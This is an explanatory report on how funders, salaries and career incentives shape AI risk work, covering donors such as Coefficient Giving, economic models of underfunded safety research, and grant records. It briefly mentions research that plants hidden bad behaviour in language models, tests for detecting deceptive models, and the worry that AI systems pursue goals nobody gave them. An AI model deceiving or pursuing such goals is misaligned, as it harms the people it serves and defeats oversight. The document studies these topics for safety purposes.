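# How funding and careers shape which work on AI risk gets done

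## Kinds of AI risk work and who pays for them

AI risk work is paid work that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include criminals using an AI model to build a weapon, and people losing control of systems that act on their own. Machine-learning researchers, lawyers, lobbyists, reporters and professors all do such work. They are paid by AI companies, wealthy donors, governments, and members of the public who subscribe to a newspaper or join a campaign. Many people in the field complain that technical work, especially inside AI companies, has plenty of money while other work has barely enough. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one classifies the work.

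People disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, doesn't match how people in the field think and talk. Research on biased algorithms fits this definition, but it is mostly called AI ethics and has its own conferences. Any total for "AI safety funding" therefore depends on which work the person counting includes.

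### Five kinds of work

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and to check whether they do. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), described the worry behind this work in its *Request for Proposals* for technical research: an AI system might come to pursue goals nobody gave it and hurt people along the way. In one type of experiment, researchers train a hidden bad behaviour into a language model, then test whether standard alignment methods find or remove it.

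AI governance research is the study of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that could manage AI risk. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance listed six areas, including liability law and international agreements. A typical project might define a "red line" for AI companies by specifying a level of dangerous capability, a test that would show a model had reached it, and what the company must do next.

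Advocacy means trying to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy, and lobbying is the part aimed at specific legislation. The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It promoted a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate advanced models. It closed after its money ran out, as a former staff member recounts in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*.

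Some work on AI risk is journalism. For *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Transformer interviewed professors, nonprofit directors and former OpenAI staff, largely about why researchers left the universities. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

Academic research includes any work on AI risk done at universities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that more than four in five ties join researchers from the same camp, safety or ethics. The study did not require access to a company's models.

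Academic research is the only one of the five kinds named after an employer rather than an activity. A professor who plants hidden behaviours in language models is doing both alignment research and academic research. Coefficient Giving's technical programme offered start-up money for new university labs. The other kinds overlap too. "Technical AI governance", one of the six areas in the governance programme, covers model evaluations and the security of model files, which an alignment researcher might also consider alignment work. The Center for AI Policy published research reports as well as briefings. An analyst at a think tank may spend one week writing a paper about incident reporting and the next explaining it to a legislator's staff.

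Fieldbuilding, which supports all five kinds of work, is spending on training, fellowships, events and career advice to bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also includes university groups and shared offices. Much of this spending trains technical researchers, but some trains policy people, so a grant total that counts all of it as "technical" overstates the funding for technical work.

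### From two small institutes to a funded field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of human-level AI. By 2005 its staff had turned their attention to the dangers. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the early funding to a small group of private donors. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, also became DeepMind's first investor after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

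Funding grew in 2015, when Elon Musk gave to the new Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The next year Holden Karnofsky started an AI risk programme at Open Philanthropy, which soon became the field's main grantmaker. The field shifted its attention from philosophical argument to experiments on working systems, and several people who led that shift worked at OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, left to start Anthropic. Newcomers entered the field by unusual routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community spread its ideas through web forums, career advising, forecasting and prize competitions.

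ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public and political attention to AI risk. Campos and Schiff write that donors turned toward policy while power shifted to industry, because only the largest companies could afford the computing hardware and wages. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models. Philanthropic funding has since grown several-fold. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Complaints from 2023 or 2024 about scarce funding may therefore be out of date.

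### Four sources of money

| Kind of work | Usual payer | Others who pay |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | AI companies for their own staff; philanthropy for nonprofits | Governments |
| AI governance research | Philanthropy | Governments; AI companies |
| Advocacy | Individual donors and a few willing funds | AI companies; members |
| Journalism | Readers and advertisers at general outlets; philanthropy at some specialist ones | |
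| Academic research | Universities and public science agencies | Philanthropy; AI companies |

Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have a business reason to pay for technical work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety research and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among activities with "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives that as the reason for keeping them in the company. This reason does not apply to research that has a public benefit but no commercial value.

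Companies pay for some policy work as well as technical research. Anthropic has been expanding its public policy team and planned a first office in Washington. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group, on condition that none of the money is used to support or oppose a candidate, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic says the gift is meant to draw more attention to the policy debate, and in the same announcement it sets out policies it favours, such as tighter export controls on chips. It is harder to find a company that pays for advocacy against its own position.

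Philanthropy funds the widest range of AI risk work. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names two of the main individual donors: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving heads the list of donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many foundations hesitate to fund advocacy, partly because US tax law limits lobbying by charities and gives donors no deduction for gifts to groups that may lobby freely. Philanthropy is also becoming harder to separate from company money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the next large wave of donations depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

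Governments fund AI risk work through testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and through science grants. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to private donors. Money from readers and members is the hardest to count. A newspaper's subscribers help pay its AI reporter, but nobody records that money as AI risk funding, and a campaign group may rely partly on small donations.

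### How an incentive reaches a person

Money can change what people do in their jobs and who takes those jobs. Outsiders can easily confuse these two effects. If a company's safety team publishes little about politics, managers may have discouraged it, or the people who cared about politics may never have applied.

Project funding shapes which work gets done mostly because applicants work out for themselves which projects are easier to fund. Coefficient Giving told applicants for governance grants that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grantmaking would probably improve their odds, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It generally preferred people at established institutions to researchers working alone.

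Salary is the most visible incentive to leave a university for a company. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. This compares students with experienced employees, so it overstates what the same person would lose by staying at a university. It still fairly reflects the temptation for a student who already has a company offer.

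Job security can draw people to lower-paid work. A tenured professor earns less than a company researcher but is very hard to dismiss. Nonprofit staff often have neither high pay nor security. Coefficient Giving's first grant to a governance project typically runs for one or two years, and renewal is decided later. Someone with a mortgage may reasonably refuse a job on those terms, even at a decent wage.

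Status among peers is harder to observe, and most of the evidence is insiders' opinions. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the community admires original research more than building organisations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a neural network's inner workings) on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Both accounts are plausible, but neither separates the effect of prestige from that of the money that came with it.

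Access to models and data matters because companies keep their best systems closed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. Access varies, and some company employees report having little more than academics do, but the belief is enough to draw people into industry. Company review can then influence what they study. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and said it shaped which projects people would take on. This is one anonymous account of one company, but if researchers avoid projects for this reason, the publication record would not show it.

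### The claim as three comparisons

A strong form of the complaint appears in *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 appeal to donors that calls the field "flush with money, yet starving for advocacy". Campos and Schiff, who have less at stake, also find the philanthropy unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. In its broader form, the complaint is that journalism and university research are neglected too. This version conflates the divide between technical and non-technical work with the divide between companies and independent groups. Redwood Research, for example, is an independent nonprofit that does technical work, and Coefficient Giving funds it generously. The broader complaint also combines three comparisons, about money, pay and networks, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

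The funding claim is that technical alignment research gets more money, relative to what it could use well, than governance research, advocacy, journalism or academic work. Comparing total funding can't test this, because experiments on large models need expensive computing and a meeting with a legislator does not. The claim would be weaker if policy and journalism grants were growing as fast as technical ones, or if good policy groups had more money than they could spend. Grants are also easy to miscount. The 2026 appeal reported only three policy grants on Coefficient Giving's 2025 list, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter named five large ones that the search had missed, including one to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author replied that they had really meant groups that can lobby without limit. Coefficient Giving has since hired a new head for its policy work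 in Washington.

A group's closure also does not prove that funders neglect a whole kind of work. The former staff member of the Center for AI Policy started writing with the belief that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funding world, the writer gave more weight to the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, but still thought that funders set the bar too high.

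The right pay comparison is between what one person could earn in alignment research and what the same person could earn in policy, a newsroom or a university. The claim that alignment research pays more would be weaker if the gap between researchers and policy staff shrank within one type of employer, such as companies or nonprofits. The higher pay would then mostly reflect working at a company or having engineering skills, rather than working on alignment. Old salary figures are a weak guide because Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries.

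The third comparison concerns professional networks, meaning the training programmes, mentors, events and acquaintances through which people find work. The Center for AI Policy's former staff member counted more than ten fellowships that train people for research and none that leads directly into advocacy. Coefficient Giving says in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that it has backed a number of training programmes in technical alignment and that other areas may be relatively neglected. The claim would be weaker if evidence showed that policy or journalism trainees find jobs at the same rate as technical trainees, or that they bring adequate networks from their old professions.

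One reply to the 2026 appeal shows how hard that last point is to judge. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience, who reported having a strong network in the relevant government departments, wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two openings in six to twelve months of looking. The obstacle looks more like a shortage of money than a thin network, since this person had contacts but few jobs to apply for.

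## Economic models of which safety work gets paid for

Markets tend to underfund work whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it, so even a lobbyist with good contacts may find few jobs working on AI risk. Economists call the share of a project's benefits that the organisation paying for it can keep its appropriability. A drug company with a patent keeps a good part of what its drug is worth to patients, but a think tank whose report leads to a better law keeps almost none of the law's value, because the law also protects people who didn't fund the think tank.

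### Why firms underfund research

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, applied this idea to science in a 1959 paper. A profit-seeking firm pays for research only while each extra dollar earns the firm more than a dollar. More spending would still benefit the public as long as each extra dollar brings more than a dollar to society as a whole. Because much basic research helps competitors and others outside the firm, firms stop spending too soon. Nelson expected firms with many product lines to spend more than others, since they could probably use a surprise finding in at least one of those lines.

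Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that research is risky and that firms can't properly insure against failed projects, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A big corporation can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, but a nonprofit with a single one-year grant can't. Research findings are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only in part, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Even when a firm could sell a finding, producing it costs no more for a million users than for one, so the best price for the public is close to zero, which leaves nothing to pay the researchers. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly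 as an input to other people's research.

Some alignment research avoids much of this trouble because it improves a product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that it also makes chatbots more helpful. A company can therefore recover the cost from its customers. Competitors can copy the method, but the company still has a better model to sell.

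Governance research is nearly the opposite. A study of how a government could audit AI companies is useless unless officials read it, so researchers give it away. If it leads to a law, AI companies pay to comply and no customer pays more. Journalism falls in between. Newspapers sell information, but rivals can repeat the main facts of a scoop within hours.

Appropriability also varies a good deal within technical research. Delaney and colleagues identified three technical areas that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had little reason to pursue: "model organisms" (models with deliberately planted bad behaviour), the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and systems that are safe by design, for example because a formal proof limits what they can do. That was a forecast from 2024, and the companies' interests may have changed since, but the reasoning still counts against the common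 complaint that treats all technical work as well funded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that exploratory safety research is probably underfunded, because its benefits spill over to others and its costs come early, and calls public grants essential.

A company could keep every commercial benefit of its research and still spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake sexual images of a real person, for example, the victim may never have been a customer.

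### Three projects with invented numbers

In this example with made-up numbers, three projects each cost $1 million and each bring the public $5 million in benefits, after subtracting any costs they impose on companies. They differ only in how much they return to the AI company that might pay for them.

| Project | Cost | Public benefit | Return to the company | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
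| Training method that makes the company's model more reliable | $1m | $5m | $3m | +$2m |
| Open test that any developer can use to detect deceptive models | $1m | $5m | $0.4m | −$0.6m |
| Research supporting a law that requires outside audits | $1m | $5m | −$0.5m | −$1.5m |

The company would fund only the training method. The open test would help it a little, but would help its competitors just as much. The audit law would cost the company money on top of the price of the research.

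A government that counted the benefits to everyone would consider all three projects worthwhile. It wouldn't need to pay for the training method, since the company will do that anyway. The open test suits an ordinary science grant. Government funding for the audit research is harder to predict, because officials who want the law may pay for the research and those who oppose it probably won't.

A donor looking for the most additional benefit would also not fund the training method, because the company was going to do that work anyway and the gift would mostly benefit its shareholders. The open test and the audit research each add $5 million in benefit. If the government has already paid for the test, the donor should choose the audit research. If it hasn't, and the donor has only $1 million, the two are tied, and the donor has to decide on other grounds, such as tax limits on lobbying or confidence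 that the benefits are real.

A donor's confidence in the estimated benefit matters a lot in practice. The example assigns the audit research a benefit of $5 million, but nobody could know that figure in advance, because the law might prevent a disaster or never come to a vote. A cautious donor could prefer the open test without objecting to policy work.

The example also shows that appropriability predicts little about total funding. It predicts which work companies will leave undone, but donors or governments may then fund that work. Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals had always carried out most basic research. Policy work will end up short of money only if donors also fail to fill the gap companies leave, and only grant records can show whether donors fill it.

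### A supply chain with one provider and many firms

Many firms that use AI rent a model from someone else, so responsibility for safety is split between the firm and the model's owner. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, used game theory to study who pays for safety when several competing firms rent a language model from one provider. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

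The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. Safety investment here means collecting data and training on it. A firm's cost per unit is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents before any additional training, and *β* measures how quickly that extra cost falls as data accumulates. The provider's data counts towards every firm's *N*, but it counts for less than the firm's own data because it is general and fits the firm's task less well.

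Tsoy found that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it expand and take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. In the model, a cut in one firm's costs is worth (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as much to that firm as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a *γ* of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If *β* is 1 and the provider does little, the firms end up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

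That can still be too little for the public. When Tsoy adds customers' gains to the industry's profits, the firms overspend only if *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* is greater than 2. In the five-firm example, this expression equals 1.5, and the firms have about 3% less safety data than they should. This measure leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, which Tsoy treats in an appendix. More competition doesn't always help, because extra rivals reduce each firm's profits and therefore the money it will put into safety.

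The provider may invest too little even if the only goal is industry profit. Spending on its training is efficient because every firm benefits at once. But the provider has already paid for the training when bargaining starts, and each firm pays only part of what the training is worth to it. If the provider gets half the gain from each deal, charges by subscription, and has data that transfers moderately well (a discount exponent of 0.5), it collects roughly a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. This result holds as long as the firms still add some data of their own. The firms would pay for more as a group, but each one negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing everyone involved.

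Frontier AI companies are the providers in this model, so the result gives some reason to doubt that profit alone will make them spend enough, even on safety work that customers value. But the model covers only toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that all the firms have the same costs, that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of business, and that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. In the basic version, the provider has no legal liability and no reputation of its own to protect. When Tsoy relaxes this assumption, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms. New liability can increase safety spending if training would prevent most of the accidents, but it also reduces profits. The model doesn't include lobbying, reporting on the industry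 or legal research, so it can't explain who pays for them.

Tsoy also leaves out the race between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models such a race, in which laboratories divide their computing power among research, customers and safety. When a rule forces every laboratory to devote 25% to safety, the racing laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. Their faster progress cancels part of the safety gain. If real companies behave this way, a large safety budget provides less protection than one would expect from its size.

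### Work that is easy to count

A funder who has decided to support a project still has to judge whether people are doing the work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, if a school pays teachers bonuses for test scores, they will spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing.

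In the formal version, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus for the measured result. Both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker spends each hour on whichever pays more, and any bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are willing to do some work for a flat wage and will divide it as the employer asks. If the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best bonus is therefore zero. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts so seldom reward finishing on time. A builder with a deadline bonus would hurry and do careless work.

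Technical alignment researchers can point to published papers and to scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Someone trying to influence legislation has much less to show, because bills pass or fail for many reasons and a lobbyist's best result may be keeping a harmful clause out of the final text. If a grantmaker decides on renewal by looking at papers, an analyst who both writes papers and briefs legislators' staff has a good reason to cut back on the briefings, even if the grantmaker likes advocacy. Short grants strengthen this pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about wages rather than grants, but renewal works much like a bonus when a person's job depends on it.

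Advocates can count some of their work, such as meetings with congressional staff. But rewarding an organisation for meetings would encourage it to meet whoever was easiest to reach. The number of meetings is also a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind.

This doesn't mean that funders should give less money to work they can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend steady pay for such work, and a grantmaker could do this by funding a policy group for several years and asking well-informed people how it is doing. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, a publisher might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. This is some reason to have separate organisations for research and advocacy, but the person who wrote a paper is often the best person to explain it to a legislator.

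### Other reasons companies pay

A company can gain from safety research without selling anything. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a good reputation for safety helps a company attract talented staff and customers, and that safety work reduces the risk of a damaging incident. In the invented example, the open test returned only $0.4 million to the company. If publishing it also persuaded a sought-after researcher to join, and that hire was worth $0.7 million, the company would make a small profit and would fund the test. Companies could therefore fund a good deal of research that looks unprofitable because it helps them hire, but they would favour work that impresses other researchers over careful work that nobody outside the company notices.

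Regulation can also make research worth paying for. Many governments are considering rules that would require companies to explain decisions made by AI, which gives companies facing such rules a reason to study how their models reach their answers. Tsoy likewise finds that higher fines for accidents lead to more spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance. If AI companies had to join an insurer that they owned together, they would in effect share the cost of research that none of them could profit from alone. Successful policy work may therefore bring companies' money into technical research, so a donor who cared only about technical research could still have good reason to pay for the audit study in the example.

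Companies may support laws that restrict them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk can fall behind faster competitors. A law that binds all of them reduces that disadvantage. If the company in the example already paid for outside audits, the new law would cost it little and its competitors a lot, and its $0.5 million loss could become a gain. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is equally consistent with this kind of self-interest and with sincere concern about AI risk. A company acting only out of self-interest would have no reason to fund research on rules much stricter than its own practice.

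Many people at these companies also care about reducing large-scale AI risks for its own sake, which was an important motive for the founders of all three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied. Delaney and colleagues accept that such values may lead to more safety research than profit would justify, but they left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which kinds of research those values would favour. They also thought profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. Staff may accept lower pay for work they believe in, which makes that work cheaper. Even so, without some other benefit, the company could break even on the open test only if it cost less than $0.4 million. Nonprofits and universities rely on the same willingness to accept lower pay, and they need more of it wherever companies pay better.

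Nelson later found the theory too narrow. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he still believed that open science speeds up progress, but thought that economists had relied too heavily on "market failure" to explain why universities do research. He argued that economists need to study universities' own traditions and scientific communities directly. A university department may do no work on AI risk because none of its senior professors is interested, regardless of what the work would be worth to a company. Nelson had also underestimated how often basic science starts from a practical problem. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley's attempt to explain it led to new physics and a Nobel Prize. Commercial work on AI models could also produce discoveries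 of that sort, with benefits well beyond the company that paid for it.

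## Grant records from donors and governments

Grant records are the most direct evidence of whether donors and governments pay for the work that AI companies don't fund, but they are incomplete because donors choose what to publish. Many donors also count a grant in the year they promise it, even if the recipient spends it over three years.

### What the largest funder reports

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than double the $168 million of the year before. In September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, and had separately committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Its earlier forecasts had varied. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. That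 spring one of its job advertisements gave about $1 billion as the year's figure for AI and biological risks together. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs governance grantmaking there, already expected about that much for AI alone.

Coefficient Giving announced three grants in 2026 that come to nearly $300 million. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, gets $160 million for alignment research, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. The Redwood and Epoch grants work out to about $35 million and $23 million a year, so the total announced in 2026 is well above what the field will spend that year.

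Much of this money pays for work other than technical research. Epoch, for example, runs benchmarks and studies the economics of AI, which is as useful to legislators' staff as to alignment researchers. Berger's letter puts the technical safety team's grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If all of those grants fall inside the larger total, technical research made up 27% of it in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Technical grants more than tripled, while money for security and fieldbuilding grew by about 60%. Berger writes that by early 2025 the team had plenty of promising research directions but was short of funding and people, which suggests that technical research outside the companies was short of money until recently.

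| Coefficient Giving's money | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety team | $46m | $157m | not published |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |
| All causes | not published | over $1bn | about $2bn expected |

The 2026 estimate for all causes comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). If the estimate is right, about half of Coefficient Giving's funding now goes to AI, and the rest includes global health and farm animal welfare.

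### The missing governance figure

Neither Berger's letter nor the September update gives a figure for governance or policy work to compare with the one for technical safety.

Subtraction may not give a reliable number. The *AI safety funder bulletin* adds up Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025 and gets $409 million from two funds: $324 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Subtracting the $351 million leaves $58 million, but that remainder could include grants unrelated to AI, and the $351 million may already include some governance money. Coefficient Giving presents the Epoch grant as an example of its growth in AI safety, though one of the two people who recommended it was Muehlhauser, the head of governance grantmaking.

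The public lists are also far behind. On 1 November 2026 they showed $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. They left out the Resolution grant, the new Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Anyone who searches the lists for policy grants, as the 2026 appeal to donors did, may miss some because nobody has posted them yet.

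The published grants are also hard to sort into technical and policy work. An older list, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, puts both kinds under one heading. It includes $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy, and $140,382 for ML4Good's technical bootcamps. Some grants belong in several categories. The nonprofit FAR.AI received $28.7 million in September 2025 for a bigger technical team, a fellowship programme and a new governance team, and the published description doesn't give the amount for each.

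One clue to the size of governance grants is a Coefficient Giving call for proposals, with a deadline in January 2026, that typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. The organisation later closed a call because it wanted its staff to spend their time starting new groups, according to Muehlhauser. In July, it made American AI policy a separate portfolio under Caleb Watney, co-founder of a Washington think tank. Its announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), says that Watney is building a team of grantmakers but gives no budget, so outsiders can't check whether funding for policy is growing quickly.

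### How much depends on one funder

Funding concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest few sources. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which its editors last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and what they might give in 2026. Adding up its rows gives these totals:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
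| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Five smaller funders | $7m | $78m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

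Many of these numbers are guesses, but correcting them doesn't change Coefficient Giving's 2025 share much. Leaving out the $85 million fund for catastrophic risks in general lowers it to 67%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports work on other subjects, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of its $34 million went to AI. Using the $29 million figure raises Coefficient Giving's share to 73%. Some money is also counted twice, because one fund may pass its grants through another, and removing these duplicates would raise the share a little more.

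The expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share to 54% in 2026 is less certain because it depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without the foundation's row in the table, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. The table also leaves out governments and what AI companies spend on their own staff.

A count of funders can overstate the number of separate fortunes behind them. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. In 2026 Moskovitz also put about $29 million into the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly half of the round's total, and promised some $5 million to a new fund called Lightcone Commons. Different people choose each funder's grants, so an applicant whom Coefficient Giving rejects still has a chance with the other two. But a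 fall in Moskovitz's fortune would affect all three. Coefficient Giving also has other donors, though, and directed over $200 million of their money in 2025 across all its causes.

Recipients' funding can look more diversified than it is. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI names five principal supporters and says that diversified funding makes it more resilient. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the record of a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If FAR.AI included the whole grant in its total, Coefficient Giving supplied up to 95% of the money.

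Grantees have found it hard to raise money from donors other than their main funder. Muehlhauser gave the search for such donors, whose money is scarcer, as one reason a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget. A gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the main funder disapproves of the organisation or that its field has been neglected.

### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

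A dataset published in 2026 covers a longer period. To trace how the field of AI safety developed, its compiler recorded 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant or an important paper. Each entry lists the year, actor, research direction, source and the compiler's confidence, plus the amount if money changed hands. The dataset counts 79 individual grants totaling $764 million. This sum excludes donors' annual totals, to avoid double counting, as well as venture capital and unfulfilled pledges.

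In this dataset, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021, then nearly tripled the next year. By 2023 it had reached $18.4 million, against $24.6 million for technical safety. The compiler describes governance funding as growing roughly 46-fold, which is correct for 2018 to 2023, but the series skips 2019, when a single policy centre was awarded $55 million over five years. Technical funding was also uneven. Open Philanthropy's annual total for technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI.

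The compiler claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is plausible judging by announcements made that year. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate) for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In the dataset, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million.

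The claim does not hold for 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving alone reports $519 million for those two years, but the dataset contains only about $335 million in grants of every kind from 2024 to mid-2026, so most of the philanthropic money must be missing. The dataset's government grants from all years total about $339 million. Even if governments had spent all of that in 2024 and 2025, they would still have spent less than Coefficient Giving.

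Several of the government entries are budgets for whole programmes, so they overstate how fast governments spent the money. Canada's C$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four. The British total also appears to include the whole of the Alignment Project, a fund that companies and private donors contributed to. The compiler noted this overlap but still listed the money under the British institute.

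The gap comes from how the compiler gathered the data. Government programmes are easy to find because they are few and large, and each has a press release. Philanthropy is spread over many small grants. One Coefficient Giving fund lists 189 for 2025, more than twice the number in the whole dataset. The same problem affects the division by subject. Fieldbuilding is the largest category, at $326 million, partly because the compiler put the British taskforce there, although it was set up to test models. Interpretability, one of the most popular areas of technical research, has only about $1 million.

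*Announcing Trace* describes a larger database, collected by the funding platform Manifund, that held over 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion in August 2026. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, some of which may be wrong, and that it guessed totals for funders that don't report any. Trace is useful for looking up who paid a particular organisation, but its labels are too unreliable to show whether governance gets its fair share.

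Money may not be what holds the government institutes back. Berger told Smith that they have had a hard time keeping staff.

### Money for universities and public-interest work

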